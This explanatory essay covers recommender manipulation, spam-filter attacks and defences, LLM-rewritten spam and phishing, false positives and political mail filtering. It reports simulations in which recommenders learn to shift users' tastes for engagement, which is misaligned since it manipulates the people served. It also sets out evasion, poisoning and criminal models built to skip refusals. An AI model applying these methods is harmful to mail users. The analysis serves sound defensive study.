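Carroll, Russell and colleagues compared one-step and long-horizon recommenders on simulated users whose tastes could change. They scored the items each user chose by both the user's tastes at the time and the user's initial tastes. They also trained a long-horizon recommender with a penalty for shifting users' tastes away from their initial tastes, or from what their tastes would have become under random recommendations.

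| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time | Score by initial tastes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The one-step recommender also changed users' tastes, though less. The penalty largely prevented these changes but reduced engagement by about 30%.

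A low score when judged by a user's initial tastes isn't always bad, since someone who has learned to love opera would get one too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and don't want a recommender that tries to keep people as they are.

These results come from an artificial environment in which the researchers made users with certain tastes behave more predictably, so that a recommender would gain by moving people towards those tastes. They say they chose this set-up so that the incentive would have an effect, that real settings may lack this property, and that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". A news item from CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, nevertheless reported that the study had "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences". Readers could easily think this referred to the apps on their phones.

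Russell is more careful in the interview than in the book, and says the claim that algorithms have learned to manipulate people comes from mathematical models. Russell calls the available data "suggestive" but not conclusive, because the companies keep most of their data to themselves.

A reasonable objection in the forum post that quotes Russell is that changing somebody's tastes is hard, so a recommender may gain very little from it compared with serving their current tastes. Such a small gain would also be hard to learn from noisy data. Introducing someone to a channel they will keep watching is much easier, and it raises later clicks without changing what they want.

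Field experiments have shown that recommenders influence people. For example, turning on X's ranking led some users to follow new accounts, and the sleep campaign was followed by weeks of extra late-night viewing. But neither result shows that a recommender had learned to change people because doing so brought more engagement. I think Russell is right about what long-horizon objectives reward, but there is no good evidence yet that a deployed recommender has learned to change people in this way.

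A platform could test Russell's claim by assigning some users to a one-step recommender and others to a long-horizon one for several months. It would then show both groups the same randomly chosen items and compare how well a separate model, trained on neither group, predicts each group's choices. If Russell is right, the long-horizon group's choices should be easier to predict.

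## What happens when senders adapt to the system?

Engineers measure a spam filter's accuracy on old messages, most of which predate the filter. Once the filter is running, spammers notice that some messages no longer bring in customers, and they write different ones. The filter then becomes less accurate, even though nobody has changed it.

A sender can sometimes get a message past a filter by adding a single word. The message in the earlier naive Bayes example had odds of 1,000 to 1 of being spam, just enough for a filter with a threshold of 0.999 to hide it. Suppose the sender keeps the same advertisement for pills but adds one word that is ten times as common in wanted mail as in spam. The odds fall to 100 to 1 and the probability to 100/101, or about 0.990, so the filter delivers the message.

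Wanted mail also changes over the years, but not to get past the filter. Retraining on recent messages handles that kind of drift, but it works less well against spammers, who will adapt to the retrained filter too.

### A game between the filter and the spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. The spammer gains something from every spam message that arrives but loses something with every change made to it, because changes take effort and can spoil the advertisement. The filter's owner gains when messages are sorted correctly and loses when they are not, most of all when the filter hides wanted mail.

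The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings a message below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. Suppose a message has odds of 1,000,000 to 1 of being spam, and each added word costs 1 and divides those odds by ten. Three words bring the odds down to 1,000 to 1, which is still just too high for the filter above, and a fourth gets the message through. The four words cost 4 in total, so a spammer who gains 20 from a delivery will add them, while one who gains only 3 will give up.

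The filter can then account for how a spammer would choose to alter messages. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities. This raises the estimated probability of spam for a message that falls just on the safe side of the threshold and contains several of the words most typical of legitimate mail.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on the collection of spam and linguists' messages that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. The simulated spammer could either add up to 20 words or replace words with synonyms. The table shows the results when hiding a wanted message counted as ten times as bad as delivering spam.

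| Filter | Spammer's method | Spam delivered (of 481) | Wanted messages hidden (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary naive Bayes | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | Adding words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Adding words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words completely defeated the ordinary filter, but the filter designed to account for this trick did about as well as if no words had been added. It also hid fewer wanted messages, because it treated a message full of undisguised spam words as probably innocent, since a spammer would have disguised it.

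Taken literally, that reasoning would make the filter deliver spam whose sender hadn't bothered to disguise it. The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows exactly how the original filter works. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that real spammers will often fail to choose the best strategy.

They also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer adding words and the filter adapting each time. When the penalty for hiding wanted mail was very high, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The spammer added the words most typical of wanted mail, so the filter learned that those words were common in spam. The spammer then switched to other words, and once spam no longer contained the first set, the filter went back to treating those words as signs of wanted mail.

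Game theorists would look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a simplified version of the game, in which every change to a message is either impossible or takes the same effort. But finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which nobody knows.

### What spammers can find out

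In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly. They asked how much an attacker could learn, and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a simple type of filter to get past it. Secrecy therefore protects a filter only while outsiders can't observe many of its decisions.

According to 150sec, early spammers' emails "disappeared into a void", with no reliable sign of which tactics were working. But anyone can open an account at a free mail provider and see what arrives in it. Gmail also returns error codes to help honest senders understand why it refused a message, and spammers can learn from them too.

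Even a spammer with little information can get a lot of spam past a weak filter. Hotoğlu and colleagues, in their review of earlier attacks, report that Lowd and Meek also got about half of the blocked spam past a filter by adding fairly few easily identified words.

### Evasion and poisoning

In all the attacks described so far, the sender changes the message and leaves the filter alone. This is called evasion, and it can work on letters, words, or whole sentences. Misspelling is the oldest form, and it can work against neural filters too. Gao and colleagues, cited by Hotoğlu and colleagues, found that small changes to the letters cut accuracy on one collection of emails from 99% to 40%.

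Defenders can undo some of these changes before the filter reads the text, for instance by correcting the spelling. They can also divide a message into parts and judge each one separately, so that a friendly paragraph at the end can't make up for the sales pitch at the top.

Poisoning is an attack on the training data. Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 wanted ones, and the word "meeting" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the wanted ones. The word is ten times as common in wanted mail, so it counts strongly in a message's favour. An attacker then gets another 1,000 messages containing "meeting" into the spam collection. The word now appears in 1,010 of 2,000 spam messages, which makes it about five times as common in spam as in wanted mail, so the filter will start to hide messages about people's appointments.

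An attacker may want this because people switch off a filter that loses their appointments. Nelson and colleagues, also covered in Hotoğlu and colleagues' review, found that an attacker could make the SpamBayes filter useless with little knowledge of it and limited access to its training data. One defence is to test how each new training message affects the filter's accuracy and discard those that reduce it. This completely blocked attacks that used a very broad vocabulary. It was much harder to stop an attacker who targeted one particular message and already knew roughly what it would say.

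The two kinds of attack can overlap. In the repeated game, the spammer only wanted to get messages delivered, but the innocent words in them also made the filter more likely to classify wanted mail as spam. If a large provider's filter learns from the "report spam" button, a spammer who controls enough accounts can also influence it by submitting reports.

### Why spam pays

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how often people respond to spam. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam for its owners, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites. The researchers sent no spam of their own. They counted how many people visited the copy of an online pharmacy and how many tried to buy something.

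Over 26 days, Storm sent about 348 million of these pharmacy emails. Roughly 10,500 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy, or one for every 12.4 million emails sent. Their purchases would have come to $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5% of Storm's activity. On that basis, the whole pharmacy campaign might have brought in about $9,500 per active day, or around $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously. They warned strongly against applying their response rates to other campaigns.

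A campaign makes money if

response rate × profit per sale > cost of sending one message

Spammers usually advertised other people's shops and kept about half of each sale, so a $100 order earned them about $50. Sending spam through a third party cost a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, about one recipient in 625,000 had to buy for the spammer to break even. Storm's purchase rate was a twentieth of this, which led Kanich and colleagues to suspect that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and didn't pay the market price.

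Paper mail cost at least 25 cents an item, so selling the same product by post would have required one buyer in 200, and sending 348 million letters to find 28 customers would have lost money.

The formula also shows the limits of filtering by text. If a better filter stops half of the spam that still gets through, the response rate halves, but a spammer with a network of hijacked computers can make up for this by sending twice as much. Kanich and colleagues note that filters drove spammers to vary their messages and send more of them. If each message cost a tenth of a cent to send, one recipient in 50,000 would have to buy to cover the cost, and Storm would have needed about 250 times as many sales.

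No one charges that for an email, and a charge would also hit charities and clubs. But a provider can deter spammers in other ways. If a sender has to build up a domain's reputation slowly and loses it after a few dozen complaints, every message puts that reputation at risk, and rewriting the text doesn't bring it back.

Most of the cost of spam falls on people other than the spammers. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, not counting harm outside the United States. Spammers have no reason to take this harm into account. Rao and Reiley add that it would have been much greater if firms hadn't spent money on anti-spam technology, so text filters are worth having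 even if they don't put spammers out of business.

### Going after the money

Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego, who also worked on *Spamalytics*, said in Scientific American's *Secret to Stopping Spam* that plugging a technical hole achieves little if it has "very little business impact on the bad guys". He and other researchers therefore followed the links in spam for medicines, software and imitation watches, and bought some of the goods to see who handled the money.

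Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, processed payments for 95% of this spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). Spammers could replace a blocked web address for as little as a dollar, but finding a new bank took days or weeks. The researchers proposed that card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. Spammers can usually change their text faster than defenders can respond, but in a passage quoted in Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email*, the researchers argue that defenders could update such a blacklist much faster than spammers could find new banks.

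The businesses behind the spam had limited room to absorb extra costs. Savage (2013) put their profit at 16.3% of revenue, with nearly all the rest going on costs. If revenue stayed the same, a rise of about a fifth in costs would eliminate that profit.

Virus Bulletin thought it an exaggeration to say that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much of their mail didn't sell anything. The second objection matters more today. Closing banks that accept card payments for pills does little against phishing, because someone who steals passwords doesn't need such a bank.

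### What language models changed

Until recently, a spammer who wanted many versions of a message had to rely on templates and word lists, which often produced clumsy text. A language model can rewrite the whole message in fluent prose. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) tested how such rewriting affects SpamAssassin, the open-source filter that combines hand-written rules with a Bayesian classifier.

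Researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, rewrite spam from SpamAssassin's public collection to sound less like spam. For comparison, they also replaced individual suspicious words with milder ones. They tried each method on emails with nearly all their original headers (technical lines that record details such as a message's route) and on emails with only a few basic headers. They counted only messages whose original version the filter had caught.

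| | Original headers | Basic headers only |
|---|---|---|
| Spam the filter caught before any changes | 1,457 of 2,361 | 189 of 2,091 |
| Delivered after word substitution | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 (0%) |
| Delivered after rewriting | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

Rewriting the whole text worked far better than swapping words in both like-for-like comparisons, 73.7% against zero and 9.4% against 0.4%. The paper's abstract compares 73.7% with 0.4%, but these figures come from different columns.

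Removing headers weakened the filter even more than rewriting the spam did. The filter missed 38% of the unaltered spam with the original headers and 91% without most of them. The 73.7% therefore applies to the 137 messages that the filter still caught without most of the headers. With the original headers, rewriting raised the share of all tested spam that got through only from 38% to about 43%.

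Rewriting cost 0.17 cents per message. Giving every recipient a different text would therefore cost $1,700 per million messages, about twenty times the price of sending spam in 2008 and more than Storm's pharmacy could ever have afforded. One new text for every thousand recipients would cost only $1.70 per million. Individual rewriting makes more sense for fraud. If each victim loses $1,000, two victims per million recipients would cover the cost of both writing and sending.

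GPT-3.5 refused about a fifth of the requests, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. But refusals protect people only if spammers can't use a model that complies, and criminals have built such models, including WormGPT and FraudGPT.

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) points out that both people and filters used to recognise many phishing emails by their bad grammar. It cites one experiment in which phishing emails written by ChatGPT, Claude and Bard got past detection systems more than 70% of the time, and another in which a filter's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT.

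Defenders can train on such messages too. Kulal and colleagues cite another experiment, in which training a neural phishing detector on altered messages raised its F1 score from 86.2% to 91.7%. F1 combines the share of phishing emails that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Kulal and colleagues' own detector corrects spelling and separates words that phishers have run together. On emails from a later period than its training data, it reached 94.26% accuracy and an F1 score of 84.39%.

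The test used 22,458 legitimate emails and 4,491 phishing emails. If the F1 score refers to phishing, as is usual, those two percentages imply that the detector caught about 93% of the phishing and raised a false alarm on about 1,240 legitimate emails, or one in 18, which is more than most people would accept from their mail provider.

### What these tests tell us about Gmail

Kulal and colleagues' legitimate emails all came from staff at the energy company Enron and date from 1997 to 2002, while their phishing emails date from 2005 to 2024. A detector could therefore do well partly by learning to tell older office email from more recent email. Josten and Weis used spam that was almost 20 years old and tested only one filter, with its default settings. They acknowledge that either choice might explain their results.

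A large provider also has evidence that these tests leave out, including its checks on who sent the message and how recipients reacted to the sender's earlier mail. The header result suggests how much such evidence can matter. The provider can also retrain its filter within days of a new trick, whereas experimenters usually attack a filter that stays fixed, sometimes by testing one word after another. Hotoğlu and colleagues consider such repeated testing impractical against a real system, where a burst of queries might give the attacker away.

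Large providers benefit from seeing the same message arrive in thousands of inboxes, but a language model can make every copy different. A test that classifies messages one at a time can't measure how much this hurts the provider's filter. A fraudster who breaks into a real person's account also gets that person's good reputation, so the text is one of the few clues left.

The finding that rewriting a message works better than swapping words probably applies to Gmail too, since it doesn't depend much on the age of the spam, but the percentages almost certainly don't. A better test would be to send new messages from accounts with ordinary reputations to several large providers, and repeat this every few weeks to see how quickly the providers adapted.

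### The same contest in feeds

Someone who wants attention on a feed has to climb its ranking. Engagement bait, such as a post that asks everyone to reply with their star sign, is the counterpart of evading a spam filter, because the sender changes the post to suit the ranking formula.

The holiday photo in the earlier example scored 0.20 with X's August weights, half from likes and half from replies. Suppose its author adds "Guess where this is!" and the predicted chance of a reply rises from 2% to 8%. The score becomes 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.50, well above the stranger's provocation at 0.24, although the photo is no better than before.

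X's rule of ignoring predicted replies to posts that fish for them would cut the score to 0.10, half of what it was without the question. Adding bait could then lower a post's score instead of raising it, and that kind of drawback deters the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game. But somebody who sincerely asks for advice about a sick dog is fishing for replies too, so this rule can also produce false positives.

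Fake accounts can distort a recommender's estimates, much as poisoned training messages distort a filter's. The simple recommender from the previous section starts by guessing that 40% of viewers will finish a new video, and gives this guess the weight of ten viewers. A dull video that only one person in five would finish would normally rank below a rival with an estimate of 50%. But if its maker buys 20 fake viewers who all "finish" it, its estimate jumps to (4 + 20)/(10 + 20) = 80%. The recommender then keeps showing it to real viewers, and it takes 30 of them, six of whom finish the video, to bring the estimate back down to 50%.

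A platform can give less weight to accounts without a history, so that a fake account takes months to prepare. Like sender reputation in email, this makes cheating harder without anyone having to judge the video, but it also gives real newcomers less influence. The number of fake accounts a platform removes is a poor measure of how well this works, because it leaves out the ones the platform failed to recognise.

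Senders can mass-produce AI content because each attempt takes little money or effort. Any recommender that explores, as X's does, has to reserve some places for posts that few people have seen. Suppose 1,000 such posts compete for 100 places, so each has a one in ten chance. If somebody adds 9,000 generated posts of similar apparent quality, every post's chance falls to one in a hundred. This harms new authors even if viewers never notice the added posts. Banning everything made with AI would be a crude response, though, since people also use AI to make things that viewers want, and a person can write bait by hand.

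X also has to decide how much to reveal. Publishing the weights lets outsiders check what the feed rewards, but shows people who want to game it which reactions to aim for. Withholding other parts makes the system harder to game and to audit. The "Under the Hood" page helps posters X has labelled by mistake, but also gives manipulators the kind of feedback that early spammers lacked.

Deciding who is manipulating the system is usually harder for a feed than for a spam filter. A pill seller who misspells "Viagra" is plainly trying to get past the filter. The Polish party that turned to more negative posts after Facebook changed its ranking used real accounts and said things its supporters wanted to share. It was posting what the ranking formula rewarded, though Facebook could still have treated it as a manipulator. Catching fake accounts would not have changed the party's incentive to post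 this way, but giving less weight to angry comments and reshares might have.

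## What do spam filters cost the people they protect?

Spam filters save people a lot of trouble. Gmail blocks 14 billion messages a day, which is between five and six per user, or about 2,000 a year. Deleting that many by hand, at five seconds each, would take nearly three hours. The filter probably does more good by stopping fraud than by saving time, since one convincing phishing message can cost somebody their savings.

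When a spam filter hides a wanted message, the recipient sees nothing unusual. This makes the harm much harder to notice than that of spam in the inbox, which the recipient can see and report.

### What a small error rate adds up to

If someone gets 40 wanted messages a day and the filter hides 0.1% of them, they lose 40 × 365 × 0.001 = 14.6 messages a year.

Most of the wanted messages that a spam filter blocks will be receipts and newsletters. If one wanted message in a hundred is important, one user would lose an important message about every seven years, and might just think that somebody never wrote back. At that rate, 2.5 billion users would lose about 365 million important messages a year. These rates are assumptions, because Gmail's advertised accuracy leaves out false positives.

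Looking for wanted messages among the spam is tedious. If the spam folder held everything the filter caught, it would contain about 140 spam messages for every wanted one.

Published measurements mostly cover bulk mail, where the rates are far higher than 0.1%. The marketing firm Lyris signed up for legitimate newsletters and alerts and found that Gmail failed to deliver 2.97% of them to the inbox and Hotmail 18.2% (Virus Bulletin, *Gmail slashes spam FPs*, 2006). Gmail's figure had been 44% a quarter earlier. Among 55 American charities, 7% of emails went to spam in 2015, down from 12% the year before (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *More Emails Reach Supporters in 2015*, 2016). Some recipients no longer wanted these emails, so the rate for letters from friends or employers is probably much lower.

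### The court order that went missing

In March 2014, a Florida court issued an order on legal fees against a local utility, the Emerald Coast Utilities Authority. The fees were as much as $1,000,000, according to LMICK's *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal*. The court clerk emailed the order to the utility's lawyers, who said they received it only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

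According to Midpage's *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017), the clerk's server had recorded successful delivery of the order, with no error message. But the lawyers' server permanently deleted suspected spam without alerting anyone. ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure* reports that a computer consultant had advised the firm against this setting and suggested paying another company to do the filtering, but the firm didn't want to spend the money. The trial court refused to reissue the order, and the utility lost its chance to appeal.

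Cases like this are rarely discovered. Here, the court had kept delivery logs and the parties were arguing over a large sum. Somebody who misses a job offer or a hospital appointment has no logs and may never learn that a message was sent. The small number of documented cases is therefore weak evidence of how often filters do serious harm.

The harm also depends on what the filter does with a message it distrusts:

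| Treatment | Can the recipient find the message? | Does the sender find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam folder | Yes, by looking there | Usually not |
| Refusal by the server | No | Usually, from an error message |
| Silent deletion | No | No |

Silent deletion is the worst of these because nobody can correct the mistake. Refusal works well if the sender is a person who sees the error message and phones the recipient, but badly if the sender is an automated appointment system whose error messages nobody reads.

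Many organisations refuse mail before any user could see it. The University of Edinburgh rejects messages from servers on its own blacklist and checks senders against three public blacklists, which it chose partly because they list few senders by mistake. Gmail now enforces its bulk-mail rules more strictly, so readers can no longer retrieve some newsletters from the spam folder.

### Comparing Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo

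In Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, Opara, Modesti and Golightly tested the spam filters of the three big email providers. They sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4, along with legitimate emails written by AI.

| Provider | Phishing stopped | Legitimate emails stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 90% | 58–66% |
| Gmail | 14% | – |
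| Outlook | 4% | 0% |

(The university's summary gives no figure for the dash.)

With 63 emails, chance could move each phishing figure by several points, but it can't explain a gap between 90% and 14%. A larger problem is that all the emails came from one language model and one research project. Yahoo also blocked about six in ten of the legitimate emails, so it was only about one and a half times as likely to block a phishing email as a legitimate one. Its filter may have responded to something both kinds shared, such as an unfamiliar sender.

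Which filter did better depends on *c*, the harm of hiding a wanted message relative to delivering an unwanted one. For every 100 phishing and 100 legitimate emails, Yahoo would deliver 10 phishing emails and hide about 62 legitimate ones, for a total harm of 10 + 62*c*. Outlook would deliver 96 phishing emails and hide no legitimate ones, for a total of 96. Yahoo did better only if *c* is below about 1.4. Hardly anyone would set *c* that low for ordinary spam, but a lower *c* is easier to defend for phishing, which does more damage.

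The university's summary concludes that current filters put avoiding false positives ahead of security. That describes Outlook in this test, but not Yahoo.

Rankings of email providers' spam filters often leave out false positives, which are wanted messages marked as spam. A 2012 comparison by Cascade Insights put Hotmail first, Gmail a close second and Yahoo a distant third, but Virus Bulletin's *'Hotmail and Gmail have best spam filter' says Cascade spam test* (2012) pointed out that the ranking ignored wanted mail.

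Virus Bulletin's tests of commercial spam filters penalised them for hiding wanted messages. A filter passed if its catch rate minus three times its false positive rate, both in percent, was at least 96, according to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010). The test contained 173,635 spam messages and only 2,502 wanted ones, so hiding one wanted message lowered the score as much as missing 208 spam messages.

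Even a careful test shows only how a provider treats one kind of mail at one time. Outlook let nearly everything through at Teesside, but it hid most of the political mail in a larger study from 2020.

### Political mail

For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) signed up 102 new email accounts to the mailing lists of 236 candidates in the 2020 American elections and collected 318,108 emails over five months. In the accounts they left alone, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican candidates' emails to spam and 8.2% of Democratic candidates' emails. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam. Outlook's rates were 95.8% for Democrats and 75.4% for Republicans, and Yahoo's gap was 14.2 percentage points.

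Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University tested whether users could change how spam filters treated political emails. In some accounts, they moved all the emails in the spam folder to the inbox every five days. After five rounds, Gmail sent 5.3% of Republican emails and no Democratic ones to spam. Outlook and Yahoo barely responded, and their gaps between the parties widened slightly. Just reading the emails made almost no difference in any of the three services. Gmail users who wanted Republican emails could therefore get them, but only by opening the spam folder, which the researchers note people seldom do.

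Republican politicians seized on the Gmail result. In *Big Tech's harmful censorship of Republican candidates* (2022), Senator Daines' office called it proof of an "attempt to tilt the scale toward left-wing candidates". In *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022), the party's three national committees, the RNC, NRSC and NRCC, told the Federal Election Commission that Google had made illegal contributions to Joe Biden and other Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint. Iqbal and colleagues had themselves written that they had no reason to believe the providers created the differences deliberately.

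The Republican National Committee sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The judges reasoned that filtering is a service for Gmail's users, and that the committee wasn't a user. They added that a duty of care towards senders could discourage useful filtering.

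No court examined whether Gmail's filter was biased, because the Republican National Committee's case failed before that stage. The committee alleged that its emails stopped going to spam once it sued, although it was sending more of them than before. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, thinks the emails may simply have resembled spam. This doesn't explain the timing, but nobody has tested the committee's account of it.

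The dispute then moved to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet, about press reports that Gmail was flagging WinRed's emails as spam while delivering similar ones from Democrats. In the letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), he warned that this might be unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. He cited news stories, complaints and the pending lawsuit, but no measurements of his own. According to The American Bazaar, Google replied that its filters use objective signals, such as whether people mark an email as spam, and apply equally regardless of ideology.

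### Why unequal filtering doesn't prove intent

Suppose two political parties each email 100,000 people. One writes only to people who signed up, and 200 of them report it as spam. The other also buys lists of addresses, and 400 people report it. If a filter hides all mail from senders with a report rate above 0.3%, it will hide everything from the second party and nothing from the first. The filter has no information about politics, and the report rates differ by only two people in a thousand. Gmail's filter uses many more signals, but any cutoff can turn a small difference between senders into a large difference in delivery.

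Some evidence suggests this happened to WinRed. Krebs (2025), a security journalist, consulted companies that run spamtraps, which are addresses set up to catch mail that nobody requested. One, Koli-Lõks, found that WinRed's emails reached its traps far more often than emails from ActBlue, the Democratic platform. Another, the blocklist operator SURBL, saw the same pattern and denied that content affected its listings. The conservative commentator Erickson, who received emails from candidates without signing up, also blames Republican consultants for abusing their lists.

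In the 2020 study, Iqbal and colleagues compared Republican and Democratic emails that were alike in features such as length, number of links or topic, and a gap of more than 40 points remained at Gmail. Wording alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap. But they couldn't match senders on how many recipients had complained or where the addresses came from, so differences in these could still explain it.

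Filtering can also do harm without anyone intending it. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell of two periods in 2025 when filters were hiding WinRed's emails. In the summer period, first-time donations were 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, until Google stopped using a blacklist that was wrongly flagging emails. Because donations fell at three competing providers, one company's politics can't easily explain the drop.

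Ellis and Powell estimate the loss over both periods at 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. That averages about $820 per donation, which seems high for gifts prompted by email. The estimate also depends on what counts as normal giving in the year after a presidential election.

Republican emails may still reach inboxes less often than Democratic ones, even though Google dropped the blacklist. According to Townhall, the partisan group Inbox.GOP reported in early 2026 that 64% of Democratic emails and 46% of Republican ones had reached inboxes over a 90-day period.

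A filter that treats all senders equally can still be unfair to recipients. If many Gmail users report Republican emails because they dislike Republicans, the filter may learn to hide those emails from supporters who signed up for them. Iqbal and colleagues say the filters may have learned from voters in this way. An experiment could test this by sending identical political messages under each party's name, from new domains with the same sending history, to people who had asked for them.

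### Who decides what counts as wanted?

Researchers usually define spam as unsolicited mail sent indiscriminately. Iqbal and colleagues report that Google defines it as whatever the user doesn't want. A charity newsletter that someone requested five years ago and now finds tiresome is spam by Google's definition but not by the researchers'. Google's definition suits a filter better, but it requires the provider to guess what each person wants, often from what other people did.

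Not opening a message can count against its sender. The American fund for Unicef found that all its emails to Gmail addresses, and 90% of those to Yahoo addresses, were going to spam, probably because many recipients never opened them, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The fund removed 850,000 inactive addresses from its list. That made sense for the fund, but it may have cut off people who were happy to glance at the subject lines and open an email only after an earthquake.

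Gmail can also send email to a "Promotions" tab, a milder option than the spam folder. When The Markup (2020) tested a new account, half of the emails went to that tab and another 40% to spam. A misfiled email does less harm in the tab because people do look at it, though campaigns complain about this too.

Since September 2026, registered political senders have been able to bypass Gmail's spam filters. They must pass identity checks and keep spam reports below 0.3% over 14 days, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*. A campaign that emails a million people can stay within that limit even if almost 3,000 of them report it as spam. Google says the program keeps users in control of their inboxes. Charities don't qualify, and Gudeman (2026), in *The BIG Gmail Inbox Shift that Nonprofits Newsletter Writers need to Know*, expects them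 to face more competition for donors' attention.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* argues that even legitimate filtering gives a few companies unaccountable power over political mail. The argument applies at least as well to small senders, who lack the political support that campaigns have.

Small senders are at a disadvantage partly because a single report has a large effect on their report rate. If a choir emails 50 people and one of them presses "report spam" by mistake, its report rate for that mailing is 2%. It would need to send at least 334 messages for one report to stay below 0.3%. A sensible filter would give less weight to a rate based on so few messages, but it would then have little information for judging the choir.

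People who run their own mail servers have the same problem and must also set up authentication themselves. Outlook.com now bounces mail from domains without DMARC, according to a headline on the site that published Alaa's figures on Gmail. The easiest solution is to pay a large mailing company with an established reputation. In the 2020 study, more than 80% of each party's emails came through four such companies.

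## Which changes to ranking leave users better off, and what do they cost?

A platform can change its ranking by adding a term to the value model, changing a weight, or dropping the formula. To judge such a change, we need to know what users gained and how much engagement the platform lost. Few trials have measured both, so we often have to guess how much engagement a platform would lose by making an improvement.

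### Adding predicted satisfaction

The mildest remedy keeps the engagement score and adds the viewer's predicted answer to a survey question:

score = engagement score + w × P(viewer says it was worth their time)

Suppose a clip of celebrity gossip has an engagement score of 0.5 and a 30% chance of a "yes" in the survey, while a cookery lesson has a score of 0.3 and a 70% chance. The lesson ranks first only if 0.3 + 0.7w is more than 0.5 + 0.3w, which means w must be above 0.5. If w is 0.1, the gossip still ranks first, with a total of 0.53 against 0.37 for the lesson.

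Khambatta and colleagues' experiment with news articles gives the clearest idea of the trade-off, although their model predicted what people would "ideally" read, not how satisfied they would be. Its recommendations attracted nearly a quarter fewer readers than those of a model of "actual" preferences, but left people feeling better off. Each person got only one article, so we don't know whether they would have come back.

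Finding out whether a ranking change leaves users better off takes months on a real platform. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a months-long trial in which academics worked with Meta to make Facebook's ranking respond to volunteers' feedback. However, people who volunteer to give feedback for months probably aren't typical users.

Some forms of engagement may also be better guides than others. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the report of an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, counts purchases, survey answers and long comments as clearer signals than clicks, likes or passive scrolling. That seems right for purchases, but long comments are a doubtful choice, given what happened when Facebook rewarded them.

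### Reliable sources and approval across political divides

The extra term can also measure quality, such as how reliable a post's source is. Kim and colleagues had young adults build news feeds from a small pool of posts, then compared each feed with the engagement-based order, using a measure that gives the top places the most weight. The participants' feeds resembled that order even less than randomly ordered feeds did. The comparison doesn't show how many clicks their feeds would have lost.

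The loss of engagement could be large. Moehring and colleagues quote a 2018 note in which Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Zuckerberg called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues disagree, because people learn from the ranking what to post. If they are right, some of the lost engagement would return once posters had adapted to a new ranking, but a short test would end too soon to record it.

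Another option is to favour posts that people on both political sides approve of, often called bridging. Suppose 80% of left-leaning viewers and 10% of right-leaning viewers would approve of one post, while 40% of each group would approve of another. The first post wins on average approval, 45% to 40%. If the ranking uses the lower of the two groups' figures instead, the second wins, 40% to 10%. X applies a similar idea to Community Notes, the corrections that users write for other people's posts, by showing a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful.

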